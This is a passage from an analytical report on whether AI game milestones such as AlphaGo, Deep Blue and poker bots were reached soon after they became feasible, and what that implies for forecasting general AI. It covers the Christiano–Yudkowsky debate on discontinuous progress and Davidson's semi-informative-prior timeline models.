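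*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) explains that Darkforest built directly on those two publications. The main change was to train the network to predict the next three moves instead of one, so that it learned more from each position. Training took about two weeks on four GPUs. The network predicted the next move only slightly better than Google's 2014 network (57% against 55%), but without any search it won 73% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 playouts per move, compared with 11% for Google's. Two people with one machine had gained about 530 Elo points in a year. With tree search added, Darkforest held 5 dan on KGS, level with Zen and Crazy Stone, and came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016. According to Brundage, the experimental Zen that briefly reached 7 dan that month had reportedly added neural networks too.

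So at least three groups were applying the same new method to Go within about a year, as one would expect if the method's availability determined when the milestone came. They weren't fully independent, since Facebook was building on both DeepMind's and Edinburgh's results. But Edinburgh applied the method without relying on DeepMind, so other groups would probably have tried it even if DeepMind hadn't.

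The announcements were even closer together than the projects, though this is weaker evidence. On 27 January 2016 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go* that his researchers had built their program in six months and that "we're getting close". *No Go*, by the Guardian's pseudonymous columnist HAL 90210 (2016), notes that DeepMind revealed AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui ten hours later. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook* suggests that Facebook may have heard about DeepMind's announcement in advance and rushed out its update.

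Darkforest could beat only amateurs, while AlphaGo had already beaten a professional. DeepMind had a far larger team and at least a few months' head start. The new method made the milestone possible, and the size of DeepMind's effort determined how soon it was reached. If DeepMind had not worked on Go, Facebook or Zen's developers would probably have reached it within a few years, given how fast both programs were improving.

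### The Ing Prize and Facebook's StarCraft bot

Go had attracted prize money long before 2014. From the mid-1980s the Ing Foundation in Taiwan ran a yearly contest for Go programs and offered NT$40 million for beating a top professional in an even match. That was about US$1.6 million according to Smart Games, the site of the Go programmer David Fotland, and over US$1 million according to computer-go.info's *Million-dollar prize on offer*, which uses a different exchange rate. Smaller prizes were offered for beating local youth champions, aged about twelve, with a head start of several moves. Programs won the sixteen-move prize in 1991, the fourteen- and twelve-move prizes in 1995, and the ten-move prize in 1997, but they never won the next one, for eight moves.

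The offer expired in 2000. That year's contest had fourteen entries, and the leading programs had full-time programmers, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*. The winner, Wulu, then lost three games to local youngsters despite receiving a nine-stone handicap.

After fifteen years of competition for the large Ing prize, Go programs were still at least nine stones weaker than strong children, who were themselves well behind the professionals. No budget seems likely to have closed that gap within a year or two using the methods of 2000, so the contest partly supports the objection that labs choose games that have become solvable. But the contest was not a funded attempt in this report's sense, because a prize pays only the winner, and only afterwards. A lab that put its chance of winning at 5% would have valued the top prize at about $80,000, hardly enough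 to pay one good programmer for a year. No large company entered on those terms, so the contest can't show what one would have achieved.

Facebook's work on StarCraft was a company project, though a small one. In spring 2017 a team there began writing CherryPi, a bot for the original StarCraft: Brood War. *CherryPi Survey* (Mella, Gehring and colleagues), the team's answers to a competition questionnaire, lists eight authors. The bot relied mostly on hand-written rules and search. It learned only which of several strategies to use against each opponent, using a simple method based on how earlier games had gone. The team described the bot as a baseline for later research on learning.

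Facebook's StarCraft bot, CherryPi, came sixth out of 28 in its first competition, according to Digital Trends. One programmer, Chris Coxe, wrote the winning bot, ZZZKBot, which won 2,465 of its 2,966 games. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* reports that in 2018 Facebook used more machine learning and came second to a hand-coded bot from Samsung. That December, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II.

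The sizes of these projects suggest that selection acts less on the choice of game than on the later decision to scale up. A lab can start a small project without much confidence of winning. DeepMind's work on Go and OpenAI's on Dota 2 both began with a few people, and Facebook put eight on StarCraft, mostly for a summer. Labs spend large sums later, if early results are good, as they were for Go and Dota 2. Facebook never expanded its StarCraft work to anything like the size of those two projects.

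Few failed projects are known, partly because a project that stops at eight people rarely becomes news. Facebook's project is known mainly because it entered public competitions. OpenAI and DeepMind chose Dota 2 and StarCraft II when no method could play either game well, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But nobody knows how many other games labs tried for a few months and dropped.

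### Angry Birds and bridge

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected Angry Birds to become feasible for AI in about three years, slightly sooner than poker. AI reached the poker milestone on time, but no program is known to have beaten the best human players at Angry Birds on new levels.

Angry Birds has had a yearly AI competition since 2012. At the first contest, in Sydney, sixteen contestants had five weeks to write a program, according to The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*. The organiser, Jochen Renz, contrasted the game with chess because a player can't calculate exactly how a tower of blocks will collapse. A program has to see the level, guess how the blocks will behave and plan a series of shots. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) argues that success depends on combining good solutions to all these problems. Humans remained undefeated in 2017,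 when Sebastian Rudolph was the best human player, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. In 2018 a student team reached the final among the programs, and the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* called beating the best human "even tougher".

No major lab has announced an attempt at Angry Birds. The comparison with poker lends some support to Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that Angry Birds was feasible and neglected. Several research groups worked on poker for years before one of them succeeded, while the teams working on Angry Birds were students and small academic groups. But the experts may have underestimated how hard it is to predict falling blocks, and years of contests among small teams can't show what a large one would achieve.

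Bridge is another game without a rich sponsor. Two pairs of players bid to name a contract, a number of tricks they promise to win, and then play with most of the cards hidden. Individuals and small companies have written most of the programs that enter its yearly computer championship. In March 2022 the French start-up NukkAI tested its program NooK in Paris against eight world champions. The champions and NooK each played the same deals as declarer, the player who tries to make the contract, and NooK did better in 67 of 80 sets. NukkAI left out the bidding, in which partners describe their hands to each other through a public code, and other programs played the defence.

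NukkAI chose the part of bridge it could win, much as OpenAI had limited Dota 2 to 17 heroes. No program is known to have beaten a champion pair at the whole game of bridge. Since the 2016 survey didn't ask about bridge, there is no forecast to show whether experts thought such a win was close.

### Deep Blue and the chess trend

Computer chess had a long record of steady progress before IBM's victory. It took about 49 years for programs to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best humans, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The machines that led to Deep Blue began in 1985 as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, and IBM hired two of its developers in 1989. Coding Horror's *Chess* lists how many positions each machine could examine per second:

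| Year | Positions per second |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 50,000 |
| 1987 | 500,000 |
| 1988 | 720,000 |
| 1989 | 2 million |
| 1991 | 7 million |
| 1996 | 100 million |
| 1997 | 200 million |

The machines' search speed rose 40-fold in the four years before IBM was much involved, and 100-fold in the eight years after. The students therefore doubled it about every nine months, and IBM about every fourteen. If the pace of 1985 to 1991 had continued, the machines would have reached 200 million positions a second in early 1995, two years before Deep Blue did.

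An early estimate of how fast a chess machine would have to be to compete for the world title also proved roughly right. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs, recalled in 2005 that he made the estimate in the early 1980s. Belle searched eight plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and played at a rating of about 2300. Thompson reckoned that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the title. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, so four or five more would take roughly 900 to 5,000 times the computation. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second, so the faster machine would have to examine between 150 and 800 million. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov at 100 million in 1996 and beat him at 200 million in 1997. Thompson thought the calculation crude, and Deep Blue also evaluated positions better than Belle did. Still, given the estimate,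 the date of a win depended only on when somebody would build a machine that fast.

IBM's Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, when a good ordinary computer had a single 300 MHz processor. IBM put up $1.1 million in prize money for the 1997 match, but figures for the cost of the whole project are press estimates, so the hardware is a safer measure of the effort. Without IBM, a computer probably wouldn't have beaten the world champion until personal computers became powerful enough. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary PC, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

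Deep Blue came up to nine years early relative to the trend for programs on ordinary computers, but on time or slightly late relative to the trend for purpose-built machines, whose speed reflected a sustained and growing effort. Chess therefore supports the second account only for a forecaster who included that effort in the trend.

### Hardware overhang

Hardware overhang is affordable computing power that nobody has yet applied. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes a test of it in chess using Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs of its time. The experimenter limited how many positions the program could search, to match the speeds of older processors, and rated its play at each limit. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second. A common desktop processor could run 70 million in 1994, three years before IBM needed a supercomputer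 to beat Kasparov. At its widest, the overhang was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

The processor dates could be off by two years, and the test didn't reproduce the small memory of old machines. A bigger problem is that no lab in 1994 had Stockfish 8 or could have written it within a year, because it drew on two more decades of chess programming. The test shows that the hardware was sufficient in 1994, but not whether the milestone was feasible. The method was also what labs lacked in poker.

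Once the method is known, the remaining cost can be worked out fairly precisely. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, DeepMind's general version of AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and gave a rating of zero to perfect play. Between random and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training was roughly

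Elo = 510 × log₁₀(F) − 430 × n − 4400,

where F is the training compute in FLOP and n is the width of the board. Ten times the training compute is worth about 500 Elo points, and twice as much wins about two games in three. Each step up in board width multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about seven.

Labs can also trade compute used in training for compute used during play. Jones found that a network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength. A lab that is 500 points short of a milestone can spend ten times as much on training or about fifteen times as much on computing during the match. If the price of computing halves every two years, it can instead keep the same budget and wait between six and seven years. A company that multiplies the usual budget by 100 therefore reaches the milestone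 about thirteen years earlier, provided that the method already exists.

These rates vary from game to game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) finds that increasing training compute adds significantly less strength in Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex. If the gain were half as large, the same 500 points would take 100 times the compute and a wait of thirteen years.

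Jones's results support the objection in one respect. His fit to small boards predicted results on larger ones well, and all his training took about 500 GPU-hours. A lab can therefore use a little compute to find out whether a game is within its budget before committing to it, and its later success will be no accident. But the history of Hex counts against the objection. Training to perfect play on a 9 × 9 board took under three hours on one graphics card. If the factor of seven held beyond the boards Jones tested, 13 × 13 would take about 300 days on one card, or ten days on thirty. DeepMind had published the method in 2017, but few people were interested in Hex, and programs passed human level on large boards only in 2020.

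AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar cases outside AI in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record. Significant progress stopped in 1939 and resumed in 1963, when the first record-breaking car with a jet engine appeared. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could get them only after 1958. As with a board game that no company cares about, few people spend money on breaking the land speed record, and AI Impacts suggests that a jet car might have come sooner if the record had mattered more.

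### How long the games had been within reach

The table gives rough estimates of how much earlier each milestone could have come if a well-funded lab had started as soon as it made sense. The estimates assume the lab had to find any missing methods itself, so they leave out the longer overhangs visible only in hindsight.

| Milestone | Achieved | Possible from about | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
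| Chess: world champion | 1997 | 1995 | 0–2 |
| Go: Lee Sedol | 2016 | 2013 | 0–3 |
| Two-player poker: specialists | 2017 | 2009 | 0–8 |
| Dota 2: champions, restricted rules | 2019 | 2017 | 0–2 |
| StarCraft II: Grandmaster | 2019 | 2017 | 0–2 |
| Hex: large boards | 2020 | 2018 | 0–2 |
| Diplomacy: top tenth of an online league | 2022 | 2020 | 0–2 |
| Angry Birds: best humans | Not yet | 2019, or still not possible | 0, or about 7 and growing |
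| Bridge: champions, with bidding | Not yet | Unknown | Unknown |

For poker, the range depends on how soon a bigger group would have found the right kind of search after the main learning method appeared in 2007. The other starting dates depend mostly on when the key method became available: deep image networks for Go, OpenAI's learning algorithm for Dota 2, and pretrained language models for Diplomacy. Any of these dates could reasonably be moved by a year or two.

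In six of the seven games that AI has won, the estimated gap is at most three years, so the objection is largely right about them. Once a method existed, somebody used it fairly soon, and one company's decision moved the date by a few years at most. But six cases are too few to support much generalisation. Even if 39% of all games had longer gaps, a random sample of six would have a 5% chance of including only games with short gaps. The six cases are also related. DeepMind worked on both Go and StarCraft II, and the method that won at Hex came out of AlphaGo.

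The sample isn't random either, because it includes a game only after somebody wins. It therefore leaves out the games with the longest gaps, such as one that has been winnable for ten years but that nobody has seriously tried. Angry Birds may be one, and there could be dozens of others.

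## Whether general AI resembles a neglected game

When DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta took on Go, Dota 2 and the full game of Diplomacy, few other people were working on those games, and nobody else was spending much money on them. The games were neglected goals, whereas general AI is now a crowded one, with many well-funded groups competing for it. The fifth premise, that general AI is like the games in the respects that matter, therefore depends on whether crowding changes how progress happens.

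Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in online chats in autumn 2021. Christiano expects AI to become steadily more useful for years before it transforms the economy. Yudkowsky thinks a single system could cross some threshold before the economy has changed much. Each thinks AlphaGo fits his own view.

### Christiano's two rules

In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Christiano stated his position as two rules that he presented as typically true. First, when a number of people are making slow, steady progress on something, he is surprised to see giant jumps and doesn't expect most of the progress to come from them. Second, if a goal is worth a lot of money, "generally a bunch of people will be trying" to reach it. Together the rules imply that general AI, which would be worth an enormous amount, will attract heavy spending long before it arrives and so will arrive gradually.

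On this view, AlphaGo's jump is unsurprising because Go was neglected. In a chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano said that somebody can "pull an AlphaGo" when a large lab takes over from a lone programmer in setting the best result, and that a field doesn't need trillions of dollars to avoid such jumps. About a week later, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said DeepMind could make so much progress because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go".

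He also tried to measure the jump, using figures that showed Go programs gaining about one stone a year since 1980 and reaching 4 or 5 dan by 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, which is close to the trend. DeepMind's best system of 2017 was rated about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. At least two of those years came from better hardware during play, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate gaps at the top. Christiano first estimated that the system was five or six years ahead, then raised his estimate to about ten.

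How early AlphaGo came depends heavily on the trend Christiano chose. On the KGS server, programs gained only one rank in the nearly four years before January 2016. At that pace, gaining four or five stones would take 15 to 19 years, and even the first AlphaGo would be more than ten years early. Brundage thought that the gains other programs had already made from deep learning slightly reduced AlphaGo's lead over the trend but didn't remove it. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, and that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points.

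### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky argues that a technology can have many precursors and still produce a sudden result. In the first chat, he wrote that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". A historian could find a precursor for every part of AlphaGo, but a graph of those precursors' playing strength would not show a smooth line.

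He similarly argues that a slightly worse AI may well exist before the important one, but may not produce the exciting result that leads to "a boardroom decision to go all in and invest $100M on scaling the AI". DeepMind came to expand its Go project in much this way.

Christiano doesn't deny that company boards make such decisions, but he doubts that any single decision can add much in a crowded field where, as Yudkowsky put it when restating Christiano's view, "everybody's already spending what they can afford". He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. His prediction of smooth progress therefore assumes that spending also grows fairly smoothly.

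Yudkowsky next objects that a particular approach can be neglected even in a crowded field. Companies were investing billions in better software in 2015, but "no other medium-sized team of 15 people with corporate TPU backing" was building anything like AlphaGo. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor were also small projects in very large fields, transport and weapons. Somebody might spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to general AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, even if far larger sums are going into AI as a whole.

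Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view requires the decisive line of research to be in the mainstream, and Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He ranked several fields from neglected to crowded: learning Atari games from very little play, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than computer vision in 2021. He estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

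Yudkowsky had raised the Atari test case himself. In late 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, and he thought the size of the improvement might refute Christiano. One estimate, itself uncertain, then put EfficientZero at about four times the efficiency of the previous method. Christiano guessed that efficiency had risen about fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so he found another fourfold gain unremarkable, especially with few people working on the problem. DeepMind also turned out to have a similar unpublished result. Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point", meaning some evidence for the other side, though both agreed it was small.

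Yudkowsky also argues that a small technical gain could have a huge effect even in a crowded field, because AI that improves AI could behave like a nuclear chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each round of fissions sets off the next. If each round is 0.999 times the size of the one before, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 times, it grows. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at AI research before it is great at it, and that the mediocre version would already be valuable enough to attract heavy investment. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough to dominate everything else. Game milestones can't settle this disagreement, because no game program did the research for its successor.

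### Where a field begins and ends

Some readers of the chats objected that Christiano's rules depend on how one defines a field. In 1903 hardly anyone was building powered aeroplanes, but quite a few people were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a defender of the rules could define the field as the new technique, which few people had been pursuing, so no surprise could ever count against the rules.

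Christiano answered by considering the tasks people want done, regardless of technique. He would be surprised if a neglected technology suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing something many people care about, even something as broad as making money. He accepted that this happens but thought it accounted for a small share of progress. A new technique usually starts out worse than the old one, and in a large market investors put serious money into it well before it catches up. Observers can then track the fairly smooth progress of both techniques and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He cited solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples.

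This makes the rules testable, and it explains why Go was neglected in a sense that general AI is not. Nobody was paying much for better Go moves, whatever technique produced them, while employers already pay for nearly everything a general AI would do. But forecasters have to be able to see the early part of the new curve. Christiano noted that large private projects can seem to come from nowhere if they work quietly, as DeepMind did when it kept its win over Fan Hui secret for three months. He was also far from certain that the transition to advanced AI would be slow. He gave about a 30% chance to a fast transition, which he defined as the world economy doubling within a single year before it had first doubled over four years.

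The second rule has exceptions too, because a large reward doesn't always attract strong competitors within a few years. Christiano gave the example of Nvidia, which he believed was selling graphics chips at about ten times their cost because its lead over rivals was so large. He had expected Google to compete harder for that market and admitted he had been wrong. He still predicted that competition would reduce the markup, but five years later Nvidia remains the leading supplier.

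### How often technologies jump

Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky on the same subject years earlier, responded to AlphaGo on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He calls an innovation lumpy when one step brings a large gain for the effort spent. A small team inside one firm can sometimes transform one product, but big lumps are rare, and most value comes from many small improvements. Nations grow much more steadily than firms because they combine the work of many teams that borrow from one another.

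Hanson then argues that a Go program, like most software products, does one narrow thing, so a lumpy gain by a small team is not unusual. General AI would need competence across almost every mental task that matters to an economy, which is closer to the scope of a nation. He therefore expects many teams in many firms to build it, with none very far ahead. He would change his mind if data on software projects showed that some class of AI programs combines wide scope with unusually large lumps. A commenter on his post gave a small example that fits his view. The program that beat the champion at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year, but no single change added more than about 80.

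AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) used 38 trends, in fields from shipbuilding to superconductors, to test Hanson's claim that big lumps are rare. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by two a year, and a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred as large.

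Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one substantial jump. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly departed from a well-established trend, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend. These rates are roughly upper limits, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. AlphaGo's lead, about ten years by Christiano's estimate, only just counts as substantial. The ratings of the best chess programs on a Swedish list had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Chess, which Christiano points out received much more programming effort than Go, did progress more smoothly.

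The kind of measure also made a difference:

| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of more than ten years | With a jump of a hundred years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product did its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |

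The comparison is rough because the last row has only six trends and some of the feature trends cover thousands of years. But AI Impacts suggests a reason to expect the pattern. If a gun that fires slightly faster than 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires slightly slower, manufacturers will pay nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the speed of guns may jump without a jump in value for money. Similarly, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way of causing explosions.

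AI Impacts excludes measures that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might rise suddenly if a rich person took an interest. It considers such jumps uninteresting because they would not have happened if anyone had cared about the measure before. Christiano thinks a milder version of this happened in Go, where some people did care but had little money.

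### How to tell that one big push would be enough

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is the best-known case of a large, sudden investment producing a new technology within a few years. Christiano called nuclear weapons "the outer limit of what looks plausible" as a comparison for AI. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell that general AI was a Manhattan Project away, meaning that a single project of that size could finish it.

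Levin and Maas use the term "runway" for the period in which a push on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme would succeed in building general AI. By then, researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries, and mostly engineering remains. Each of those projects took about 0.4% of American national income at its peak, a share worth about $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas were writing. They assumed that a comparable push for general AI would be 10 to 100 times larger than any existing AI project and beyond the means of private companies.

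A push that comes too early fails, whatever its size. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its income on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the problem into parts. They describe a problem that many people can work on at once as having a large surface area. They suggest several signs that the surface area of general AI has grown:

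- Researchers can list separate sub-problems that would add up to general AI if solved.
- They know how performance rises with computing power, data and training time.
- Progress depends more on things money can buy than on rare insights.
- Several approaches to each obstacle are available at once.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Laboratories or governments with inside knowledge suddenly change what they spend or how secretive they are.

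Go had several of these signs in December 2014. Maddison and colleagues had shown that larger networks played better, and researchers could test each new version in a few hours of games. Poker lacked the third sign until 2017, because extra processors did little to make up for the lack of a way to search when cards are hidden.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that general AI would have a runway but that the field had not reached it. Their main evidence was the last sign. Five technology companies each had research budgets of more than $10 billion a year, but no AI lab had secured even a few billion a year. They also thought the field might already be on the runway, if scaling up existing methods was enough. Another possibility was that there would be no runway, because one final discovery would suddenly make existing machines far more capable.

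By that sign, Levin and Maas would judge differently today. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than half of what they thought only a government could afford. But some of that money pays for running products for customers, and investors can misjudge how close a goal is. Levin and Maas give the example of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on an ambitious AI programme that, in their view, started long before the runway.

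### Four differences between games and general AI

| | Games | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Few, and rarely more than one with a large budget | Several dozen projects by 2020, now including some of the richest companies |
| Commercial reward | Publicity and research experience | Sales along the way, with much larger ones expected later |
| Finish line | A named opponent or a rank | No agreed test |
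| Link to products | Almost none | Developers sell many of the systems they build on the way |

The number of competitors weakens the analogy most. In Go, one company increased the hardware about fiftyfold and the number of people working on it perhaps tenfold within a couple of years. OpenAI's computing budget has grown about 1,700-fold since 2017, but that took nine years, an average of about 2.3-fold a year. Another fiftyfold increase, from $50 billion, would bring it to $2.5 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP. No company could surprise forecasters with an increase that large, though one could still surprise them by finding a neglected method within the field, as Yudkowsky expects.

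Investment decisions still matter for general AI. The trend so far reflects years of growing budgets, and it will continue only if developers keep raising them or find cheaper methods. Forecasters who extended the trend in Go missed a sudden rise in effort, and those who extend the trend in general AI could similarly miss a slowdown.

Commercial reward also weakens the comparison. A lab that won at Go had no further reason to fund a stronger Go program, and OpenAI and DeepMind both stopped work on their games once they had the victories they wanted. A developer of general AI can earn more from each improvement, so one success is less likely to end the work. But commercial reward can also draw effort away from what general AI needs, because customers pay for what is useful this year, and the missing ingredient of general AI, if there is one, may not be useful that soon.

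A lab could decide to beat Lee Sedol, estimate the cost and know when it had succeeded. General AI has no such clear goal, and Levin and Maas think a large push needs one about as clear as landing on the moon. There may therefore be no single attempt date to forecast, only a long series of budgets. The achievement date also depends on how general AI is defined. The surveyed researchers, for example, gave two nearly identical milestones dates almost 70 years apart.

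Because developers sell their systems, outsiders also get more warning. The public didn't know about AlphaGo until it had beaten a professional, but anyone can compare each generation of a commercial model with the last. Christiano expected this in 2021. He predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, which would speed up programming considerably long before general AI. Yudkowsky replied that general AI would come from a project that aimed at it, since building it on purpose is easier than building it by accident, and that a research prototype could be far ahead of anything on sale. Both can be partly right, because the leading developers sell products while pursuing general AI, and they don't release everything they build.

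General AI also covers many separate abilities, and some attract little investment. Companies compete to automate programming, but few have a reason to fund a system that beats the best human players at Angry Birds. If general AI has to match people at every task, as the survey definition requires, its date could depend on the last few tasks that nobody considers worth funding. A sufficiently general system might learn those tasks without work aimed at them, in which case their neglect would matter little. If it doesn't, developers will have to choose to work on them, as they did with Go.

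## Forecasting models that count effort and money instead of years

A forecaster who thinks that effort drives progress can estimate how much work or computing power a milestone needs and, separately, how fast people will supply it. If a company triples its budget, the expected date moves earlier, but the estimated difficulty stays the same. Tom Davidson built a simple model of this kind for general AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the same arithmetic works for board game milestones.

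### Counting failures

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when developers would build programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and no more expensively. He based the estimate only on how long and how hard people had tried without yet succeeding, and ignored what AI systems could do at the time.

Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1 in (n + 2) chance. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 it had failed for 64 years, which makes the chance of success in the next year 1 in 66, and about 20% over the next 16 years. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956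 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster replace the 2 with a larger number, k:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (k + n).

Before anyone has tried, the chance is 1/k, so k expresses how hard the goal looked at the outset. (In Davidson's full formula, a further setting controls how quickly failures lower the chance. The version above corresponds to his usual choice.)

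To find the chance of at least one success in m trials, the forecaster multiplies the chances that each trial fails and subtracts the product from 1. The first trial fails with chance (k + n − 1)/(k + n), the second with chance (k + n)/(k + n + 1), and so on. Nearly all the terms in the product cancel, and the result is m / (k + n + m − 1).

Counting each calendar year as one trial, Davidson used 300 as his central value for k and thought 100 to 1,000 was a reasonable range. He based these numbers on loose precedents, such as how long other ambitious scientific projects had taken, and considered the arguments fairly weak. With k = 300, the chance of general AI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

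### Five researchers or twenty

Now suppose that a trial is one researcher-year, meaning one person working for one year. Suppose also that people have spent 100 researcher-years on a hypothetical board game without beating the champion, and that k is 100. If five people work on the game next year, the chance of a win that year is 5/204, or about 2.5%. If twenty people do, it is 20/219, or about 9%. Reaching an even chance of a win would take another 199 researcher-years, which is about forty years with five people or ten years with twenty.

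A forecaster who counts calendar years would miss this difference. At five people a year, the first 100 researcher-years took 20 years, so the matching value of k is 20 and the chance for next year is 1/40, again 2.5%. The two methods agree as long as the field stays the same size, but when a company adds fifteen people, the calendar forecast remains 2.5%.

AlphaGo's team had about 15 people, at the lower end of Brundage's count, and worked for about two years, or 30 researcher-years. In the invented game, that much extra effort would give a 13% chance of a win within two years, compared with 5% for the calendar method. This is an improvement, but a win would still look unlikely. The method also counts a researcher-year spent on tree search in 2008 the same as one spent on deep networks in 2014, which was probably worth much more.

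Davidson's model partly deals with this by letting the forecaster choose the date from which failures count. A forecaster might decide that failures before deep networks became practical are weak evidence of what a team could do with those networks. Resetting n to zero raises the chance from 13% to 23%. Choosing the date requires knowledge of the game's methods, which a count of people doesn't provide.

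### What counts as a trial

For general AI, Davidson prefers to count each 1% rise in the total researcher-years so far. He derives this from a model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ.

Here A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is above zero if earlier discoveries make later ones easier and below zero if they make them harder. Davidson assumes it is less than 1. Since L is the rate at which total researcher-years, R, accumulate, the equation implies that A grows roughly in proportion to R^(1/(1 − φ)). A 1% rise in R therefore always raises A by about the same percentage. If each of these increases in A has the same chance of producing general AI, so does each 1% rise in R.

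Measured in this unit, the same added effort counts for more toward a neglected goal than a crowded one. Adding 20 researcher-years amounts to about 18 trials in a field that has already received 100, but only a fifth of a trial in a field that has received 10,000.

Davidson chose the starting chance so that the researcher-year model would match the calendar model if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. But the number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so each year contained ten or eleven trials instead of four. This roughly doubled the chance of general AI by 2036, to 8%.

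He tried a third unit, a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone had used to develop an AI system. To convert researchers into compute, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a fixed standard of image recognition 44-fold in seven years. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled over that time, so he estimated that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute.

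| One trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The table gives Davidson's estimates of the chance of general AI between 2020 and 2036. The estimate in the last row jumps partly because he also put half his weight on the idea that failures should count only from recent years, when labs could first afford as much computation as a brain might use. Averaging over all the versions, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

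The compute version needs a forecast of spending, and Davidson made two. In the cautious one, the most expensive training run before 2036 would cost $100 million, and in the aggressive one $100 billion. His central assumptions gave a 7% chance of general AI by 2036 with the cautious forecast and 13% with the aggressive one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), computing for a leading training run already costs about $500 million, five times the cautious forecast.

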